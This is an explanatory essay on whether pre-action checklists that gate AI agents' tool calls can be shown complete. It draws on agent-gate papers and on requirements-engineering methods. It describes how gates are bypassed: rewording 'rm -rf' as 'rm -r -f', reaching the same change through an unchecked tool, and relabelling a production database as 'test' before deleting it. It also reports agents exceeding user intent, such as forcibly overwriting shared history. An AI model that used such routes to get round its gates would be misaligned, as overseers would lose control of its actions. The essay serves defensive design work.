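# Can a Finite Pre-Action Checklist for AI Agents Be Shown to Be Complete?

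## What is a pre-action checklist, and what would make it complete?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by operating other software, such as by editing files, querying databases, moving money or deploying code. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so the people who run agents often use a gate, which stops a proposed action until there is a decision to allow it, deny it, or escalate it to a person or a higher authority. Many gates work from a pre-action checklist, a finite set of questions written in advance that apply to every action the agent proposes.

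Anyone who relies on a pre-action checklist would like to know that it leaves nothing out. Whether anyone can show this depends largely on what "complete" means. The word can refer to at least four properties here, and the weakest holds even for gates that are plainly unsafe.

### How a gate intercepts an action

A language model cannot delete anything by itself, because it only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with particular parameters. Ordinary software around the model, usually called the framework, reads the request and runs the function. The Model Context Protocol specification (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own. It also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but leaves the form of that interaction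 to the application's developers.

The gate sits between the request and the function's execution. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, define this execution boundary as the last point at which a system can deny a proposed action before it has an outside effect. In practice, a framework offers a hook there, which is a slot for extra code. The framework runs this code before the tool and waits for its verdict.

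The documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a tiny example. A script reads the shell command that the agent wants to run and denies it if the command contains `rm -rf`, the usual Unix way of deleting a folder with everything in it and no confirmation. When the agent proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`, the hook blocks it. This is a checklist with one question. It's also a checklist with an obvious hole, because `rm -r -f /tmp/build` does exactly the same thing and does not contain the string. (The script exists to teach people how hooks work, so the hole is no great criticism of it.)

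One remedy is to rewrite each proposal into a standard form before checking it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) does this for a gate that can permit, defer or deny. Three e-mail requests with their fields in different orders are converted to the same request, so they get the same decision. Reordered fields are easier to handle than shell commands, which offer many more ways to express the same action.

### An agent that wants to delete a database

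Suppose a company has an agent that keeps its cloud bill down. The agent finds a database called `orders-test`, sees no recent traffic on it, and proposes to delete it. The gate has five questions:

- Q1: Is the agent's credential valid?
- Q2: Is deletion among its permitted actions?
- Q3: Does the target carry the label "test database"?
- Q4: Is there a backup less than 24 hours old?
- Q5: Has a named person approved?

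The deletion runs if and only if all five answers are yes. The list is reasonable and probably better than what many companies have, and each question guards against a familiar way for a deletion to go wrong. Q2 relies on someone having already decided what this agent may do. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) reports that, in its working group's experience, organisations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should have authority to do in a given setting.

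### The Open Agent Passport

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, March 2026) describes a gate of this kind, called the Open Agent Passport, and includes its full decision procedure. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops and operates the implementation in the paper, so the performance figures come from an interested party. But anyone can check the algorithm, which is fifteen lines long.

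The passport is a signed credential that lists an agent's capabilities and its limits, such as a maximum payment. Separate policy packs each contain the rules for one kind of action.

The procedure first checks the passport's status and denies the call unless the status is "active" (Q1). It then denies the call if the passport doesn't list the requested capability (Q2). Next it looks up the policy pack for that capability and denies the call if there isn't one, so an agent can't use a capability that has no rules. It then checks the agent's assurance level against the minimum set by the pack. This level measures how thoroughly the identity behind the agent has been verified, on a scale from self-attested to government identity documents and bank statements.

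Now the rules. A rule pairs a condition with a reason for denial. In the pack for refunds, for instance, one condition is that the amount exceeds the limit per transaction. The procedure tests the conditions one after another, and the first that comes out true ends the matter with a denial. Q3 and Q4 would live here, turned round: deny if the label is anything other than "test", deny if the backup is older than 24 hours. If no condition is true, one check remains. Should the passport carry a flag that requires approval, the decision is to escalate, which is roughly Q5. Otherwise the call goes through. Every outcome produces a signed log entry. (In Uchibeke's implementation the escalation step exists only on paper so far, and companies that need a person's approval build that part themselves.)

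This procedure handles missing capabilities and missing rules differently, which matters for completeness. Capabilities follow default deny, meaning that the gate refuses whatever nobody has expressly allowed. If a passport omits a capability the agent needs, the agent can do too little. The rules in a pack are reasons to refuse, and a call that matches none of them passes, so a missing rule can let the agent do too much.

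The other choice concerns where the facts come from. Uchibeke deliberately limits the rule language to guarantee that every evaluation finishes. Rules can compare numbers and test membership in finite sets, but they cannot use loops or recursion or access anything outside. A rule therefore cannot query the backup system, so for Q4 the age of the backup has to arrive as a field with the tool call. The algorithm has no step that compares this field with the actual backups. If the agent fills in the field, the check relies on the agent's own report.

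*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap. In its gate, a trusted component takes a snapshot of the real system and derives the facts from it. Claims made by the model or in tool outputs don't count as evidence, so the model can't get a refund approved by stating that the customer has agreed to it.

### Who answers the questions

A fixed rule can compute the answer to every question in the Passport. Even one check of this kind can be effective. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested a hard rule that no tool call that changes data may run before a verification step has succeeded. Without the rule, 4.3% of such calls ran unauthorized. With it, none of 467 did, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before (a score of 0.490 against 0.462, a difference within the noise). *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) concludes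 from similar experiments that such rules help only when the state of the system determines whether the policy allows the action, the tool would otherwise let the violation through, and the agent's tasks actually lead it into the violation.

Fixed rules can't answer many of the questions worth asking before a deletion, such as whether the user wanted it. Some gates use a second language model for these questions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate that combines fixed rules with a model. The rules allow tools that cannot change anything and edits inside the project folder. Everything else goes to the model, which reads the user's messages and the proposed calls, and whose instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block. The gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent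 had gone beyond what its user wanted.

The sample of fifty-two is small, but the misses are informative. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the model correctly identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (the proposed code change), and the model treated this as permission to forcibly overwrite shared history.

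A model's answers can also depend on details that shouldn't matter. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran (2026) rewrote tool calls as shell commands while keeping the request, the history and the effect of the action the same. On one benchmark, the rate of blocked harmless actions rose by 21 to 47 percentage points for four of five specialised guard models and didn't change for the fifth.

People answer the remaining question, Q5, less reliably than one might expect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers met a permission prompt containing a clearly dangerous command while working on coding tasks. They caught it 13.6% of the time, while the company's model-based gate blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. In ordinary use, people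 approve 97% of prompts.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about, so the true figure is likely higher for an engineer looking after her own database. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems. Even then, a "yes" to Q5 means only that somebody pressed a button. Sankar and colleagues' gate makes the record more precise, because each approval is valid only once, for one exact action with its exact parameters. An old approval therefore can't be reused for a new deletion, but the gate can't ensure that anybody reads the prompt.

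### Four meanings of "complete"

Uchibeke calls the Passport complete because its algorithm returns a decision for every valid combination of tool call, passport and policy. A checklist with this property is total. The proof consists of checking that every branch of the algorithm ends in a return.

Totality is useful because somebody will switch off a gate that gets stuck on an odd input. Five yes-or-no questions have 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of answers, and the rule "allow on five yeses, otherwise deny" covers all of them. The rule "always allow" also covers all of them, is deterministic and never crashes, but it approves every proposed deletion.

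Totality gets slightly harder once answers can be missing. With "unknown" as a third answer, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible sets of answers. Wu and colleagues distinguish evidence that is unknown, missing, expired or in conflict, and accept none of these as satisfying a requirement. The wording of a question also matters. Suppose Q3 were "Is this a production database?", with "no" as the good answer, and the database had no label. A program that only checks for a "production" label would find none, answer "no", and allow the deletion. Sankar and colleagues guard against this by treating a missing fact as an error that blocks the action, rather than as a false fact.

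A total gate also checks only the calls that reach it. *CAGE* (2026) mentions a stress test of Claude Code's auto mode, which found that the agent could make the same change to a system through a tool the classifier did not check.

Case coverage is a stronger property, which holds when a person or program has examined every combination of the variables in the model. For example, once a gate has settled Q1 and Q2, it might allow an action if the label is "test" or a named person has approved it, and deny it otherwise. This gate is total, but it would allow an approved action on a production database with no backup, quite possibly without anyone ever having considered that combination. Going through all 32 rows of the table would reveal it in an afternoon, and for larger tables software can prove that no row is missing.

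The table can't reveal that a column is missing. Suppose the finance team has a month-end report that reads from `orders-test` because someone set it up that way three years ago. All five answers are still yes. The row with five yeses now includes both the case where nobody will notice the deletion and the case where the accounts fail to close, and examining the row more carefully doesn't separate them.

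To do better one has to begin from what the gate is for. Let the goal be that no deletion destroys data which someone still needs. An obstacle is a possible condition under which the goal is not met: the target holds live data, say, or the backup doesn't restore. A list of obstacles is domain-complete when their absence, together with what is known of the domain, guarantees the goal. In symbols, with obstacles O₁ to Oₙ, domain knowledge Dom and goal G:

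¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom ⊨ G

The domain knowledge might include "test databases contain only copies of data that exists elsewhere" and "only the test suite reads from them". Given those two statements, ruling out the obstacle "the target is not really a test database" is nearly enough to show that the goal is met, and requirements engineers have formal methods for proving such claims. Unlike case coverage, such a proof bears on the outcome. If somebody had checked the second statement, they would have found the month-end report, which contradicts it.

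A proof that deleting `orders-test` is safe doesn't help if nobody has checked its premises. An engineer may have loaded real customer orders into `orders-test` last month to reproduce a bug and left them there. The proof would still be valid, but its premise that `orders-test` holds only test data would be false, and the agent would delete real orders.

When most people hear that a safety checklist is complete, they probably think of open-world completeness, which means that no condition in the real world, modelled or not, makes an approved action harmful. The conditions to rule out include the finance report, the leftover orders, a court order to preserve the company's records, and a storage arrangement under which deleting the database also deletes its backups. In that last case, the answer to Q4 was true when the gate checked it and false a second later. It is easy to add more conditions,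 and there is no obvious point at which to stop.

The Passport does not claim open-world completeness. Uchibeke's list of things it does not defend against begins with actions within the agent's authorized scope that have unintended side effects. Deleting `orders-test` after five yes answers is an example of such an action.

Other designers of gates acknowledge similar limits. Wu and colleagues state that an approval under their scheme does not establish that the evidence is true or that the outcome is right. Sankar and colleagues proved their decision procedure correct with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but note that the proofs do not catch errors or omissions made in turning a written policy into formal rules. *Agenra* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for requirements missing from the policy.

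*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of this literature, found that all the access-control papers in its collection assume the policy is correct and examine only whether the gate enforces it. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it means that the strongest guarantees available cover only whether the list is followed, so readers who see "completeness" in one of these papers should check which kind it means.

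Missing questions are also a practical problem. *If unsure, ask. Never guess*, a proposal on the forum of the AI platform Hugging Face, describes a checklist under which any "unknown" answer halts the agent. In one of its cases, an agent that was supposed to book a gym class cancelled the booking of the person ahead of its user on the waiting list. No rule required that a cancelled booking belong to the user. In the post's words, this condition "was never a check". The long discussion that grew out of the proposal acknowledges that completeness of the list is an unsolved problem and relies instead on holding someone accountable afterwards.

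### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

All five answers can also be yes without any unusual facts about the company. Suppose the agent may also edit database labels, a permission that seems harmless for a program that tidies up cloud resources. If it relabels a production database as "test" and then proposes deleting it, the answer to Q3 is yes.

The Passport judges each call separately. Uchibeke acknowledges the problem with this, giving the example of a series of small transfers that add up to more than a single transfer would be allowed to move. A draft of the next version keeps running totals to catch this. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) formalizes the problem as a mismatch between a test on single actions and a policy on whole sequences. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) give an example from accounting, in which a person may draft payments and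 approve payments, but may not do both for the same payment. They conclude that authorizing every step in a sequence is necessary but not sufficient for authorizing the sequence.

Adding a question about whether the agent changed any of the facts that the other answers depend on would deal with this. Sankar and colleagues do something similar by letting rules refer to earlier events. But then the model's variables include the history, so the table of cases no longer has 32 rows.

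### Breadth against answerability

A list with a single question, "Would this action cause harm?", leaves nothing out. It covers the finance report, the court order and the relabelled database. If something always answered that question correctly, the gate would have open-world completeness with one item. The failures of the five-question list therefore can't be due only to its being finite, even though there are endless ways for things to go wrong.

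Let w be the full state of the world at the moment of the proposal, and let q(w) be the set of answers the checklist gives in that state. The gate's decision depends only on q(w). Suppose two states produce the same answers, but deletion is harmful in one and harmless in the other. Any rule based on the answers must treat the two states alike, so the gate will either allow a harmful deletion or refuse a harmless one. A checklist is good enough when no such pair of states exists, however many questions it has.

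Finiteness is an advantage in some respects. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) bases its gate on a finite set of action types so that it can prove that nothing the model writes will trigger an action that is outside the set or denied by the policy. The paper describes this as a guarantee about authorization, not behaviour.

Nobody can reliably answer the question on the one-question list. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) came close to testing this directly in *OSGuard*. They showed language models a user's instruction, the current state of a computer screen and a proposed next action, and had them classify the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The best model classified 79.9% of 324 cases correctly, and it made no mistakes on ordinary steps from ordinary tasks.

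The models struggled with tasks where the researchers had left the instruction unchanged but altered the surroundings so that an obvious shortcut became dangerous. In one, the user wants their YouTube history cleared, but the browser also holds history from other sites, which should be kept. On actions from such tasks, the best score was 0.48 out of 1, averaged over the three categories so that a model can't do well by favouring the most common one. When the same model guarded an agent through 45 whole tasks of this type, the number that had an unsafe result fell from 17 to 15. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones would presumably do better. But the notation above would lead us to expect this pattern, because whether an action is harmful depends on w, and the model had only a screenshot, a description of what was on the screen, and the instruction.

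Designers therefore narrow the question. They want to know whether anyone would miss the data, but neither a rule nor a model can settle that. "Is this a test database?" is easier to answer, and "Does it carry the label 'test'?" is easier still, since a program can check the label in a millisecond without error. Each step makes the answer more reliable but adds a few more situations where the answer is yes and the deletion does damage. The first step lets through a test database that finance depends on, and the second lets through a production database with the wrong label. Most of the gaps in the five-question list come from narrowing the questions until a gate can answer them. Broader questions would leave fewer gaps but produce more wrong answers.

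It is also possible to avoid harmful approvals entirely, by approving nothing. A gate that denies every call is total. It even meets the definition of open-world completeness, since there are no approved actions for any condition to make harmful. (The strictest level of the Passport's own adversarial test gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of zero dollars, and no attack on it succeeded.)

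In one set of experiments, Sankar and colleagues tested a milder version of this by giving agents permission to read but not to write. The success rate of attacks that tried to misuse the agent directly fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. For a telecom company's agent, whose legitimate tasks rarely involved writing, the success rate on those tasks barely changed (75.1% before and 75.3% after). In travel, finance and law, the tasks that needed a write failed.

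A claim that a checklist is complete therefore means little unless it comes with an account of what the gate still lets an agent do. The company could add a sixth question about whether any other system has read from the database in the past 90 days. That would distinguish the abandoned database from the one that the month-end report depends on. But a person would also have to investigate before an agent could delete any test database that a forgotten script still polls once a night.

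## Can completeness be proved against a written model?

Completeness can be proved against a written model, and a computer can prove the simpler kinds in seconds. The proof applies only to the model, so a lot depends on what the model includes. Requirements engineers, who work out what a system must do before anyone builds it, have long experience with such proofs. Programs that search decision tables for missing cases go back to at least 1968.

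### Gaps and conflicts in a decision table

A decision table sets out which conditions lead to which decision. Suppose the company with the cloud bill finds that its five-yeses rule blocks too much. It keeps Q1 and Q2 but replaces the other three questions with a table that also allows escalation. Let B mean that there is a backup less than 24 hours old, and A that a named person has approved. (The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ stand for "not", "and" and "or".)

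| Label | Allow if | Escalate if | Deny if |
|---|---|---|---|
| test | B | ¬B ∧ ¬A | never |
| production | A ∧ B | ¬A | ¬B |

Most people would probably let this table through a review. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw (1996), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, describe two checks that a program can run on each row. If the conditions in the row are c₁ to cₚ, the checks are:

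- Coverage: c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₚ = true
- Disjointness: cᵢ ∧ cⱼ = false, for every i ≠ j

Coverage means that in every case, at least one condition in the row holds, and disjointness means that no two hold at once. A row that passes both checks always gives exactly one decision.

The "test" row fails the coverage check. Its conditions combine to B ∨ (¬B ∧ ¬A), which simplifies to B ∨ ¬A. This is false when there is no fresh backup but somebody has approved the deletion. Whoever wrote the row presumably assumed that nobody would approve a deletion before the gate requested approval.

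The "production" row passes the coverage check but fails disjointness. When there is neither an approval nor a backup (¬A ∧ ¬B), the table gives both "escalate" and "deny", and the result depends on which column the programmer tests first. Changing the "test" row to escalate on ¬B and the "production" row to deny only on A ∧ ¬B repairs the table.

The table also needs a row for every label. If some databases are labeled "staging", or have no label, and the table has no row for them, checking the existing rows won't reveal the gap. A program can report the missing row only if someone has given it the full list of possible labels.

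### What the checks found in aircraft software

Heitmeyer's group, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, tried the checks on the requirements document for the flight software of the A-7, a Navy attack aircraft. A team of computer scientists from the laboratory and a team of the engineers who maintained the software had already reviewed the document carefully.

The checker examined 36 condition tables (the kind used above), with 98 rows in total, and reported 19 errors. Two were false alarms, which the researchers resolved by hand. The other 17 were real failures of coverage. In nine of them, the table gave no behaviour for the third value of a variable called Slewing. Three more arose because a revision of the document divided steering into four phases instead of three, and nobody updated all the tables to match.

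Heitmeyer and colleagues have a good explanation for why only coverage errors survived the reviews. A reader can spot two overlapping conditions from the table alone. To spot a missing case, the reader must also know all the values a variable can take, which the document gave elsewhere or not at all. The checker's main advantage was that it required a definition of every variable's possible values.

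In a second experiment, the checker examined tables that describe how the software moves between modes of operation. It found 57 violations of disjointness in 700 rows. For instance, one event could switch the navigation system into either of two modes. A few of the 57 probably weren't errors, because some of the events may be impossible in practice. The whole analysis took 245 seconds on a workstation of the time.

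The second experiment had no coverage check. In its notation, the mode stays the same if no row applies, so a mode table cannot have a gap. This is convenient, but it also removes any evidence that somebody forgot a case.

Defaults have the same effect on a gate. Any table passes the coverage check if its last line is "otherwise deny." The Open Agent Passport also passes, because it allows any call that matches no reason for denial. A designer who wants to find forgotten cases should therefore run the check before adding a default to handle the remaining ones.

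Heimdahl and Leveson built a similar checker and applied it to large parts of the specification of TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision. Heitmeyer and colleagues report that the checker detected errors that an extensive manual review had missed. *Deterministic transitions*, a slide from researchers who later checked an early version of the specification by another method, gives an example in which identical conditions allowed the system to move from sensitivity level 4 to either level 2 or level 5. Their check also found this conflict.

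Evidence from both aircraft projects suggests that people are poor at this sort of checking and should leave it to software. When reviewers did such checks by hand to certify the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada, the software engineer David Parnas observed that the routine work distracted them from the harder safety questions. Reviewers of an agent's gate also have harder questions to answer, starting with whether the table has the right columns.

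### Criteria for a specification as a whole

Coverage concerns the values that conditions can take. It doesn't deal with answers that arrive late, arrive twice or never arrive. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues (1991), in *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems*, set out a broader list of criteria for finding errors in a specification, with particular attention to robustness and ambiguity. *Where may formulae come from?*, a lecture slide, gives four of them:

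- The software should use all the information from its sensors.
- The specification should cover behaviour before startup, after shutdown and while the system is offline.
- Every state needs a transition for every possible input, including a timeout.
- The conditions on the transitions must yield deterministic behaviour.

The last two are essentially coverage and disjointness, extended to systems that have a memory and a clock.

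Lutz, who had studied the software errors of two NASA spacecraft, turned the criteria into sixteen plain questions, the *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*. This finite checklist is used to review specifications, and several of its questions expose weaknesses in the five-question gate.

One criterion is whether the specification says what to do when an expected input doesn't arrive. The backup system may not reply when the gate looks up the answer to Q4, so the gate needs a deadline and a decision for when it passes. Another is whether the specification says how long data stays valid. Suppose the backup is 23 hours and 55 minutes old when the gate checks it, and the named person takes ten minutes to approve. By the time the deletion runs, the backup is more than 24 hours old and the answer to Q4 should be "no".

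The question about sensors is the most interesting because it can reveal a missing column. Under the checklist, software that ignores some of the available data is a sign that the specification has probably left out a required function. The cost-saving agent noticed `orders-test` because the database had no recent traffic, so the company evidently records traffic, but none of the gate's five questions uses that record. An engineer who followed this up might add a question about which systems read from the database, and would find the finance team's month-end report if the record went back far enough.

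This works only because the company happened to be collecting the right data. Its monitoring would not reveal a court order to preserve records. Such criteria can show that a specification is "internally complete", which an earlier paper in the same line of work, *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification*, defines as closed with respect to the questions and inferences that its own information allows. A specification that never mentions the courts can still meet this definition.

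### Proving that a list of obstacles is complete

To find a missing question systematically, one has to start from the goal, as in the definition of domain-completeness. Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), work this out in formal logic. The symbol ⊨ means that whenever everything on its left is true, the statement on its right is true as well. Given what is known of the domain, Dom, a condition O is an obstacle to the goal G if it meets two requirements:

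- {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G: if O occurs, the goal fails.
- {O, Dom} ⊭ false: O is possible in this domain.

The second requirement keeps dangers that can't occur off the list. In one of the paper's examples, an alarm must sound when a running device has low pressure. This goal would be defeated if the alarm stayed silent while the device was both running and starting up, but the device can't do both at once, so there is no need to guard against that case.

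A list of such obstacles is domain-complete if G follows from Dom whenever none of them occurs.

The paper's example concerns an aircraft that has just landed. Pilots slow it down partly by reverse thrust, which redirects the force of the engines forward. The goal is that reverse thrust be available whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway. The software relies on the wheels to tell it about the aircraft's movement, so the goal splits into two parts (read ⇒ as "always implies"):

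- Assumption about the world: MovingOnRunway ⇒ WheelsTurning
- Requirement on the software: WheelsTurning ⇒ ReverseThrustEnabled

A programmer can make the requirement true. The assumption depends on the world, so this is where to look for obstacles. Suppose the engineers know three facts about wheels:

- D1: WheelsTurning ⇒ WheelsOut
- D2: WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬WheelsBlocked
- D3: WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬Aquaplaning

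Each fact yields an obstacle. The aircraft may be moving on the runway with its wheels not out (O1), with its wheels blocked (O2), or while aquaplaning (O3), which means sliding on a film of water so that its tyres don't grip. In each case the corresponding fact implies that the wheels are not turning, so the assumption fails.

To prove this list complete, we must show that if none of the three obstacles occurs, the wheels of an aircraft moving on the runway are turning. In that case the wheels are out and not blocked, and the aircraft is not aquaplaning, but nothing known so far implies that the wheels are turning. D1 to D3 all start from the assumption that the wheels are turning, and none of them can be used in the other direction. All three are consistent with a moving aircraft whose wheels are out, free and on dry ground but are not turning for some fourth reason.

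The proof succeeds once the engineers add another fact:

- D4: MovingOnRunway ∧ WheelsOut ∧ ¬WheelsBlocked ∧ ¬Aquaplaning ⇒ WheelsTurning

With D4, the assumption follows in one step, but D4 amounts to saying that there is no fourth reason. D1 to D3 show only that each obstacle belongs on the list, so the claim that nothing else belongs there depends entirely on D4, which somebody has to know already. Van Lamsweerde and Letier likewise conclude that completeness is relative to what is known about the domain.

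The proof is useful even if it is circular, because it rests on specific statements that are easier to challenge than "our list is complete." D4, for example, is about wheels, so a landing-gear engineer can read it and think of an aircraft for which it is false.

### The landing at Warsaw

Van Lamsweerde and Letier say only that the example comes from "a real plane incident". The incident is the crash of Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993. The crew expected a crosswind and came in with the right wing low, but by then the wind was largely from behind. The right main wheels touched the runway about nine seconds before the left ones.

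An A320 has an interlock that prevents the thrust reversers and spoilers from deploying in the air, where they could cause a crash. Spoilers are wing panels that reduce lift and press the aircraft onto its wheels. The interlock allowed reverse thrust only when both main legs of the landing gear carried weight. It allowed the spoilers under the same condition or when the wheels were spinning fast enough, but on the wet runway the wheels spun too slowly. The crew therefore couldn't use the reversers or the spoilers until the left leg came down, and by then the aircraft had passed much of the runway. It ran off the end and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died. The investigators attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions and considered the aircraft's design a contributing factor.

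The interlock was a gate with a short list of conditions, and it worked as its designers intended. The software couldn't directly determine whether the aircraft was on the ground, so it used the conditions as a proxy. For nine seconds the aircraft was on the ground in every sense that mattered to the pilots, but the conditions were not met. The gate's refusal caused the harm, which shows that a gate is not always safe when it denies an action.

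The accident also shows how D4 can be wrong. The three obstacles don't include one main leg still being in the air. During those nine seconds the left wheels were out, not blocked and not aquaplaning, but they weren't touching the runway, so nothing turned them. An engineer who had accepted D4 would have had a valid proof that the list was complete, even though it lacked an obstacle that occurred at Warsaw.

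### Generating the obstacles by machine

Van Lamsweerde and Letier find obstacles by starting from the negation of the goal and working backwards through the domain properties. This takes skill and patience, and they had no software for it. Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, in *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness* (2012), automate most of the work by alternating between model checking and inductive learning. Model checking searches all possible runs of a model for one that breaks a given rule, while inductive learning looks for a general rule that fits some examples and excludes others.

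The running example is a train that must stop when the signal is set to stop. The model includes two facts: the train stops only if the driver responded, and only if the signal was visible.

1. A program builds a model of every behaviour that the known facts allow.
2. The model checker looks for a run that violates the goal. It finds one in which the signal changes to stop and the driver ignores it.
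3. The model checker looks for a run in which the goal is met. It finds one in which the signal changes to stop and the train stops. The search excludes runs in which the signal never changes to stop, because these satisfy the goal trivially and there is nothing to learn from them.
4. The learning program looks for a condition that is true of the bad run and false of the good one. It proposes "the signal is at stop and the driver is not responsive".
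5. An engineer decides which of the proposed obstacles are likely and severe, and can also add facts that the proposals bring to mind. The negations of the chosen obstacles go into the model, and the cycle begins again.

In the second round, the model checker finds a run in which the signal changes to stop and something then blocks the view of it. The learning program proposes the obstacle "the signal is at stop and is not visible". In the third round, the model checker finds no violations, so the two obstacles together are domain-complete. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the method always converges on a domain-complete set, provided the goal is consistent with the known facts.

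The two facts about the train have the same form as D1 to D3 in the runway example, but there is no stated counterpart to D4. Neither fact excludes a train that fails to stop for a third reason. The model checker found no such run, so something else in the model must have excluded it. The model has no event for a brake failure, and the learning program can only combine conditions from the vocabulary it receives. The list can therefore omit brake failure and still be complete for this model.

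### The London ambulance comparison

The larger test used London's ambulance dispatch system, whose failures had led to an official inquiry. Alrajeh and colleagues compared their method's results with the obstacles that Van Lamsweerde and Letier had already derived by hand for the same system. The method produced all of those obstacles and some others.

One goal was that an ambulance sent to an incident should be at work there within 11 minutes. The obstacles included the ambulance going out of service on the way, the order to go being retracted, and the ambulance losing its allocation to the incident. The automated method also found obstacles that the manual, pattern-based analysis had missed. These matched real cases in the inquiry's report, in which ambulances had failed to reach incidents because of incorrect allocation.

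Some of the most useful results were oddities in the model. In one run, an incident counted as resolved before any ambulance had set out. This showed the engineers that one of their facts about incidents was too weak, though it posed no danger to patients. Another proposed obstacle revealed that the model allowed crews to use equipment on patients who didn't need it.

The comparison supports the method, with some reservations. Alrajeh and colleagues don't report how many obstacles either analysis produced, so readers can't tell how much the automation added. Van Lamsweerde was an author of both papers. The benchmark was another analysis based on much the same description of the system, so agreement between the two shows that the software is at least as thorough as an expert with a given model, but not how many causes of failure were missing from the model.

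The method used by Alrajeh and colleagues still needs an engineer. The program sometimes proposed conditions that were too general, such as treating an unresponsive driver as an obstacle even when the signal was not at stop. Someone also has to decide when to stop refining. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend searching exhaustively for obstacles to safety and security goals. For other goals, they would stop once the remaining obstacles are acceptable, which is a judgment about risk and cost.

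### Does the backup survive the deletion?

The same test can be applied to `orders-test`. Let the goal be that after a deletion, the company can recover all the data that anyone still needs. Q4 seems to secure this, since it requires a backup less than 24 hours old. Written out as a proof, the argument has four premises:

1. Before the deletion, there is a backup less than 24 hours old.
2. The backup still exists after the deletion.
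3. The backup can be restored.
4. Nobody needs anything that entered the database after the backup.

The goal follows from these four, but Q4 supplies only the first. The second is easy to overlook because people usually assume that things stay as they are unless something changes them. The second is false when deleting the database also deletes its backups.

This omission is visible in van Lamsweerde and Letier's formulation because the proof can't be completed without the second premise. An automated method can miss it. In the logic that Alrajeh and colleagues use, the modeller lists the events that make each changeable fact true and the events that make it false, and the fact keeps its value between those events. A modeller might write that a backup begins to exist when the nightly job runs and ceases to exist when the backup expires. Since "delete the database" isn't on the list of events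 that end a backup, the model contains the second premise without anyone having stated it. The model checker would then find no violation, and the proof would succeed.

So the choice of notation affects which omissions are noticed. A modeller can guard against this omission by checking whether each action the agent may take could change any of the facts the gate relies on. For a gate with five questions and a dozen permitted actions, that means sixty checks. This is tedious, but it would also have revealed that an agent could relabel a production database as "test" and then delete it.

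The company can deal with the missing premise in several ways once someone has found it. Van Lamsweerde and Letier distinguish eliminating an obstacle, making it less likely and tolerating it. The company could eliminate this one by copying the backup to a separate account before any deletion. It could narrow Q4 to "Is there a backup less than 24 hours old that is stored independently of the database?", which a program can answer if the storage service reports the backup's location. Or it could leave Q4 alone and record the second premise as an assumption about the storage service, which somebody would have to recheck whenever the company changes provider.

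The third premise is harder to turn into a question. The only convincing way to show that a backup can be restored is to restore it, which may take hours. The fourth premise concerns what people need, which the database doesn't record.

### Checking an agent's policy with a solver

All of these tests can be phrased as a search for a counterexample, and this is how one would run them on an agent's policy. A solver is a program that takes a logical formula and looks for values that make it true. To test a gate, one gives it the formula

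(the gate allows the action) ∧ Dom ∧ ¬G

If the solver finds values, they describe an action that the gate would approve even though the goal fails. If it proves that no such values exist, the gate's questions are domain-complete for this goal and this Dom.

Suppose the gate allows a deletion if the label is "test" or a named person has approved it, and the goal is that every deleted database has a fresh backup. The solver might return "label: production; approved: yes; backup: none", the combination that nobody had considered. An engineer can read this without knowing any logic. After somebody edits a policy, the same technique can search for an action that the new version allows and the old one denied. Such an action is often easier to judge than the whole policy.

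A solver's ability to always finish depends on the language the rules are written in. Heitmeyer and colleagues note that the general problem is undecidable, so no program can settle every case, and that they were looking for restricted forms of rule for which a program can. The Open Agent Passport's rule language is already simple enough for a solver to settle every case. Amazon Web Services designed Cedar, its open-source language for access rules, with similar limits so that a tool can translate policies into formulas for a solver.

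Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that their gate applies its rules correctly. This kind of search for counterexamples complements those proofs because it can show that the rules themselves let something through. A person still has to write G and Dom. Leveson, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, makes the general point that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that complete formal models don't exist for complex physical systems.

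The quality of the result for `orders-test` depends on a few sentences in Dom. If Dom contains "only the test suite reads from test databases", the solver will report that deleting a test database harms nobody. If the engineer leaves that sentence out, the solver will return a case in which some other system still reads from the database. The solver can't identify that system as the finance team's month-end report, so somebody has to find out whether such a system exists.

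## Do HAZOP guidewords cover every deviation?

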